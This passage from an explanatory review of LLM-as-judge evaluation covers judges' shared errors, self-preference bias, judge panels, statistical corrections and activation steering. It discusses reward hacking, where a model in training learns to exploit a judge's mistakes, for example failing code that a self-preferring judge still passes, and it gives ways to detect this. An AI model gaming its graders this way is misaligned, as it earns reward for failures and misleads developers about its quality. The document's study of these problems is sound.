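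Fixed weights also carry any bias in the individual marks into the verdict, such as GPT-5's leniency towards its own code. Suppose the judge wrote the bulleted Moon answer and wrongly marks the tidal criterion as met. With the original weights, that answer's score rises from 0.76 to 1.00, above the plain answer's 0.90. The program then returns the wrong winner, even though it adds up the marks correctly.

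Pan and colleagues found errors of this kind in judgments of ordinary chatbot answers. They took 23 pairs of answers for which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different answers, and told four reasoning judges to withhold a verdict when the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. In all of these cases the judge's own marks showed no conflict and its verdict followed correctly from them, so computing the verdict outside the judge would not have changed it.

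Even a person's marks can be a poor substitute for someone else's. In MultiPref, another set of human comparisons, Pan and colleagues picked a winner only when no criterion favoured the other answer. The result contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when they used that rater's own marks, but in 28.8% when they used the average marks of three other raters. A developer who sets the weights must therefore still decide whose reading of the criteria the judge should reproduce.

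### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often misread criteria in the same way, so a second judge exposes fewer errors than it would if the judges erred independently. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without writing text. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Average weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more heavily, was 0.38 to 0.70 between judges and 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and labels.

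The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each dataset. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The researchers estimated that independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For Decider, another classifier-like model, the observed rate was 86.5% and the estimate was 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

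Some of these "errors" may be defensible. On the datasets with several raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric doesn't mention. On a set of essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human marks were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the marks from Jev or any of the LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch also consider shared training and overly literal reading as possible causes, but can't separate them with their data.

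Judges can share errors, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a criterion verdict is right. But shared errors don't necessarily bias a ranking. If all judges mark essays too strictly, every generator loses points, and the order changes only if some lose more than others.

Verdicts also depend on which company's model is the judge. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), five open models disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after a correction for how each judge used the scale. *Autorubric* compares Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,793 pass-or-fail verdicts about research reports. They disagreed on 600, and in 452 of those Gemini gave a pass and Claude a fail, so much of the disagreement could come from Gemini being more lenient. But agreement also varied across the three systems under test, with a kappa of 0.65 for the weakest and 0.40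 for the strongest.

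## What can correct the bias that a rubric leaves?

Suppose two models deserve scores of 70 and 72 on a benchmark of pass-or-fail items, and the judge gives the weaker one a 4-point bonus. With 5,000 items, the random error is only about 0.65 points per model, but the weaker model's expected score is still 74, compared with 72 for the stronger one. Adding items makes the wrong ranking more likely. The weaker model comes out ahead about 76% of the time with 500 items and 99% with 5,000.

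A bias that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking. A bias reverses the order of two models only if it favours the weaker one by more than the true gap between them.

### When the judge supplies the reward

A uniform bonus can also cancel out in reinforcement learning, if the training compares several answers by one model to the same prompt. Adding 4 points to every answer doesn't change which one scores highest. But a judge with self-preference misses some failures and catches others, so the bonus isn't uniform, and training rewards the failures the judge misses.

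Suppose GPT-5 grades programs written by a copy of itself, half of which fail their tests, and it correctly passes the rest. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench. At that rate, more than a quarter of the programs it passes would be failures. At the 1.9% rate they measured for unrelated models' failures, only about 2% would be.

Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and to make training stall and degrade sooner. They did not test this. They are most concerned about tasks that only one system can both solve and grade. There is firmer evidence that training can exploit a preference for length, but it comes from 2023 experiments by Singhal and colleagues that used learned reward models without rubrics.

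A developer can look for both problems by tracking answer length during training and having people grade a sample at intervals. If the judge's scores keep rising while the human grades stay flat, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

### Code and judges from other families

If code can check a criterion, using it instead of the judge removes the judge's bias completely. For other criteria, such as whether medical advice conveys the right urgency, the simplest change is to use a judge from another lineage. That judge has no answers of its own in the comparison, but it also needs to be accurate, because it may distort the scores in other ways. As a judge on HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.0, which gave GPT-5 an undeserved advantage of 2.6 points. Gemma 3 27B, which is related to neither model, underrated GPT-5 by 7.5 points and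 overrated Claude by 0.3, so it distorted the comparison three times as much as GPT-5 did. Neither judge's error changed the order, because the reference panel put GPT-5 17 points ahead. Gemma's error probably arose because it doesn't distinguish well between good and mediocre answers.

### Voting with several judges

A panel limits how much one judge's preference can count. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of the largest judge from each of five families. The table compares each member's self-preference ratio with the ratio for the whole panel when it graded that member's outputs:

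| Member | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, panel | IFEval, alone | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the vote significantly lowered the ratio for every member except Qwen. None of the changes on IFEval were significant.

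The panel was still about four times as likely to wrongly pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. A false pass needs three votes, so at least two judges from other families must have made the same mistake as GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's bugs are probably hard to spot, which would also explain why the panel's ratios for the weaker programmers, Gemma and Llama, are well below 1. The drop from 20 to 4 may overstate the improvement, because GPT-5's own ratio has a tiny denominator. A panel with more lenient members would have a larger denominator, and so a lower ratio, even if it treated GPT-5's programs the same way.

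Pombal and colleagues conclude that panels help mainly because their judges are accurate, and less because the judges come from different families. Their regression covers all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but it can't support this conclusion because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of their joint vote. More accurate panels also have *higher* averages, probably because GPT-5 is among the most accurate judges and has the highest ratio on both benchmarks.

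They also found that removing criteria on which the judges often disagree reduces self-preference. This is useful for finding badly worded criteria, but it can also remove the difficult parts of a benchmark, and it doesn't catch mistakes that the judges share. To look for shared mistakes, the researchers examined criteria that every generator had failed. The right verdict for these criteria is always "not met", so any agreement beyond chance must come from shared errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the five judges scored 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval, although the IFEval figure rests on only 60 verdicts per judge.

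*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9/4.13 = 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391 = 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

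The choice of judges on a panel also affects the outcome. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced panel that had a judge from each of the four model families in their study. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Family preference doesn't explain all of these changes, because any change of judges alters some close verdicts, and these older models also have strong position bias.

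A more basic problem is that judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compares five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
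| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task constraints (checkable) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On acceptable language, the judges agree with one another as well as people do, but their agreement with people is only 58% as high. Averaging several judges improves agreement with people up to a point. If all pairs of judges correlated equally, the average of five would correlate at about 0.30 with one person's scores, and the average of an unlimited number would reach 0.35, slightly below the correlation between two people's scores (0.357). On the checkable criterion, a single judge already reaches most of the level of agreement found between people.

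### Correcting a score with human labels

Human labels can show how often a judge is wrong, and a developer can then correct the score for those errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening, where a test with known error rates has to estimate how common a disease is. It takes three steps:

1. People label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the judge marks the same answers. Suppose it passes 90 of the correct ones, a sensitivity of $q_1 = 0.9$, and rejects 70 of the wrong ones, a specificity of $q_0 = 0.7$.
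2. The judge alone marks 5,000 answers from the model under test and passes 72% of them, so $\hat p = 0.72$.
3. The developer calculates the corrected accuracy:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.72 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.70$$

The formula works because the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72. This judge overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.2.

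The correction makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the 95% interval is about ±8.5 points, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so marking more answers with the judge would barely narrow it. If people graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the model under test instead, the interval would be ±6.4 points. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, it is worth using only if both are at least 85%, or higher if the model's true accuracy is far from 50%.

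Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met this standard, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, the correction still reduced the average error for all six models tested, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to separate adjacent models on a leaderboard.

### Why one correction may not fit all models

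The formula assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, and self-preference violates this assumption. Suppose the judge passes 30% of a rival's wrong answers but 43% of its own. The developer measures the error rates on the rival's answers and uses them for both models:

| Model | True accuracy | Judge's raw score | Corrected with the rival's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
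| Judge's own | 70.0% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| Rival | 72.0% | 73.2% | 72.0% |

The correction fixes the rival's score but increases the judge's false lead from 2.7 to 4.5 points, because it divides the raw difference by 0.6, which magnifies any remaining bias. Using separate error rates for each model would make both scores right.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure on real data. The judge Mistral Large marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for which the right answers were known. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

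| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human-label average, adjusted by the judge | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on Gemma's answers and 1.38 on Qwen's, where guessing would give 1. A judge from the Gemma family, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly put Qwen ahead, so family preference does not explain the result.

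The last method in the table, PPI++, gets the direction right because it starts from human labels of each model's own answers:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose people mark 68% of a labelled sample as correct, and the judge passes 71% of that sample and 73% of the full test set. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 68 + 0.5 × (73 − 71) = 69%. The method sets $\lambda$ close to 0 when the judge's verdicts carry little information, which limits the error a bad judge can add. But every new model needs its own labels, and in this example the estimate was still too high.

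Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. A clear difference between models is a reason to reject the shared correction, but it can still be wrong when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the difference could have been due to chance and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

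### Correcting individual verdicts

Training and best-of-N selection depend on individual verdicts, and a corrected average doesn't show which of those to change. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the judge's confidence in each pairwise verdict. Suppose a judge reports 80% confidence on pairs where it favours the longer answer, but people prefer that answer only 65% of the time. CaLLM learns to lower such confidences to about 65%. It does this for many groups of pairs at once, a goal called multicalibration. It uses a numerical summary of how the two texts differ to find groups that nobody has named.

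Across five sets of human preferences, calibration error fell by a median of about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points. Giving CaLLM explicit labels for the length groups reduced the remaining error in those groups by an average of 32%.

These gains required many labels. The datasets had between 709 and 73,900 comparisons, and CaLLM trained on four fifths of each. Position error after the correction was 2.8% on the largest set but 13.4% on the smallest, where its accuracy was no better than that of the best alternative. With tens of thousands of labels, CaLLM is partly learning human preferences directly, so the gain in accuracy doesn't come only from removing bias. Since it treats human choices as correct, it doesn't remove any preference for length or polish that the raters share.

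The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $g$ be a named group, such as pairs with exactly one answer from the judge's family. The difference between the judge's average confidence and the human preference rate in that group, within any confidence band $I$, is at most

$$\max_I \frac{\alpha\,\tau_g}{P(g, I)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the calibration error that the method allows, $\tau_g$ is a measure of random variation in the group, and $P(g,I)$ is the share of all pairs that belong to both the group and the band. With a single band, $\alpha = 0.01$ and typical confidences between 70% and 75%, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points for a group with 10% of the pairs and 4.5 points for a group with 1%, so the guarantee is weakest for rare groups.

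The guarantee covers groups that nobody has named only if the numerical summary of the texts captures the judge's error pattern. It also applies only to pairs like those in the labelled data, so it might not cover a new model with an unfamiliar style.

### Combining many judges with a few human votes

A developer who ranks models with LLM judges can use human votes to adjust the ranking. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first estimates and removes each judge's position bias, then extracts the ranking the judges share. In the simplest version, human votes only set how strongly to trust this shared ranking. In a more flexible version, the votes can also change the ranking itself.

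A formula in the paper shows when relying on the judges pays off. With $N$ models and $n$ human comparisons, the expected extra error in predicting new human votes is approximately

$$\frac{N-1}{2n}\ \text{ from human votes alone} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta + \frac{1}{2n}\ \text{ with the judges' shared ranking}$$

where $\Delta$ is the part of the human preferences that the shared ranking can't reproduce. For 20 models, the judges help as long as $\Delta$ is below $9/n$. More human votes reduce the other terms but leave $\Delta$ as it is, so at some point the judges do more harm than good.

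Cai and colleagues tested this with 21 judges and more than 410,000 judgments. On 20 models from Chatbot Arena, it took about 800 human votes to reliably produce a usable ranking from votes alone, while DIAL agreed well with the held-out human ranking using fewer. DIAL also stayed accurate when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose answers only by their position. However, position is the only judge bias that DIAL models. If all the judges favour long answers, that preference becomes part of the shared ranking, and only the flexible version can correct it.

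*BayesJudge* also allows for mistakes by the human raters. It estimates how often each rater confuses wins, losses and ties, so that a careless rater's vote counts for less. This requires letting raters declare ties, because forced choices hide them. If 60% of forced choices favour answer A, the true figures could be 60% for A and 40% for B, or 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% ties. Like DIAL, *BayesJudge* models position as the only judge bias, so a judge's preference for its own style would look like better quality.

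### Correction without human labels

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's bias generally cannot be estimated from its verdicts alone, without expensive human labels. A verdict depends only on the sum of the bias and the quality gap between the answers, so a larger bias combined with lower quality for all the judge's own answers can give exactly the same predictions. No number of verdicts can determine which combination is right, so the size of the correction depends on what the developer assumed at the start.

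The same is true of length bias, so length-controlled win rates also rest on an assumption. Position bias is the exception, because a developer can swap the order of the answers. A developer can add information by using the consensus of other judges in place of human labels, but must then assume that the consensus is unbiased, and the Indian-language study gives reason to doubt that.

Another approach is to change the judge's internal calculations while it runs. Pombal and colleagues cite *Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg and colleagues, 2025), which uses activation steering to suppress self-preference. In a common form of steering, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, on two contrasting sets of examples. For self-preference, one set could contain cases where the judge wrongly favoured its own answer, and the other cases where it judged fairly. The difference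 between the two sets' average activations gives a direction, which the researchers subtract from the model's activations during new judgments.

Like PINE, steering requires access to the judge's internal calculations. Choosing the examples still requires labels that show which preferences were undeserved. A correction that is too strong could make the judge reject its own answers when they are better. Removing a judge's preference for its own text also won't fix errors with other causes, such as passing a faulty program because the judge gets Python's rounding rule wrong.
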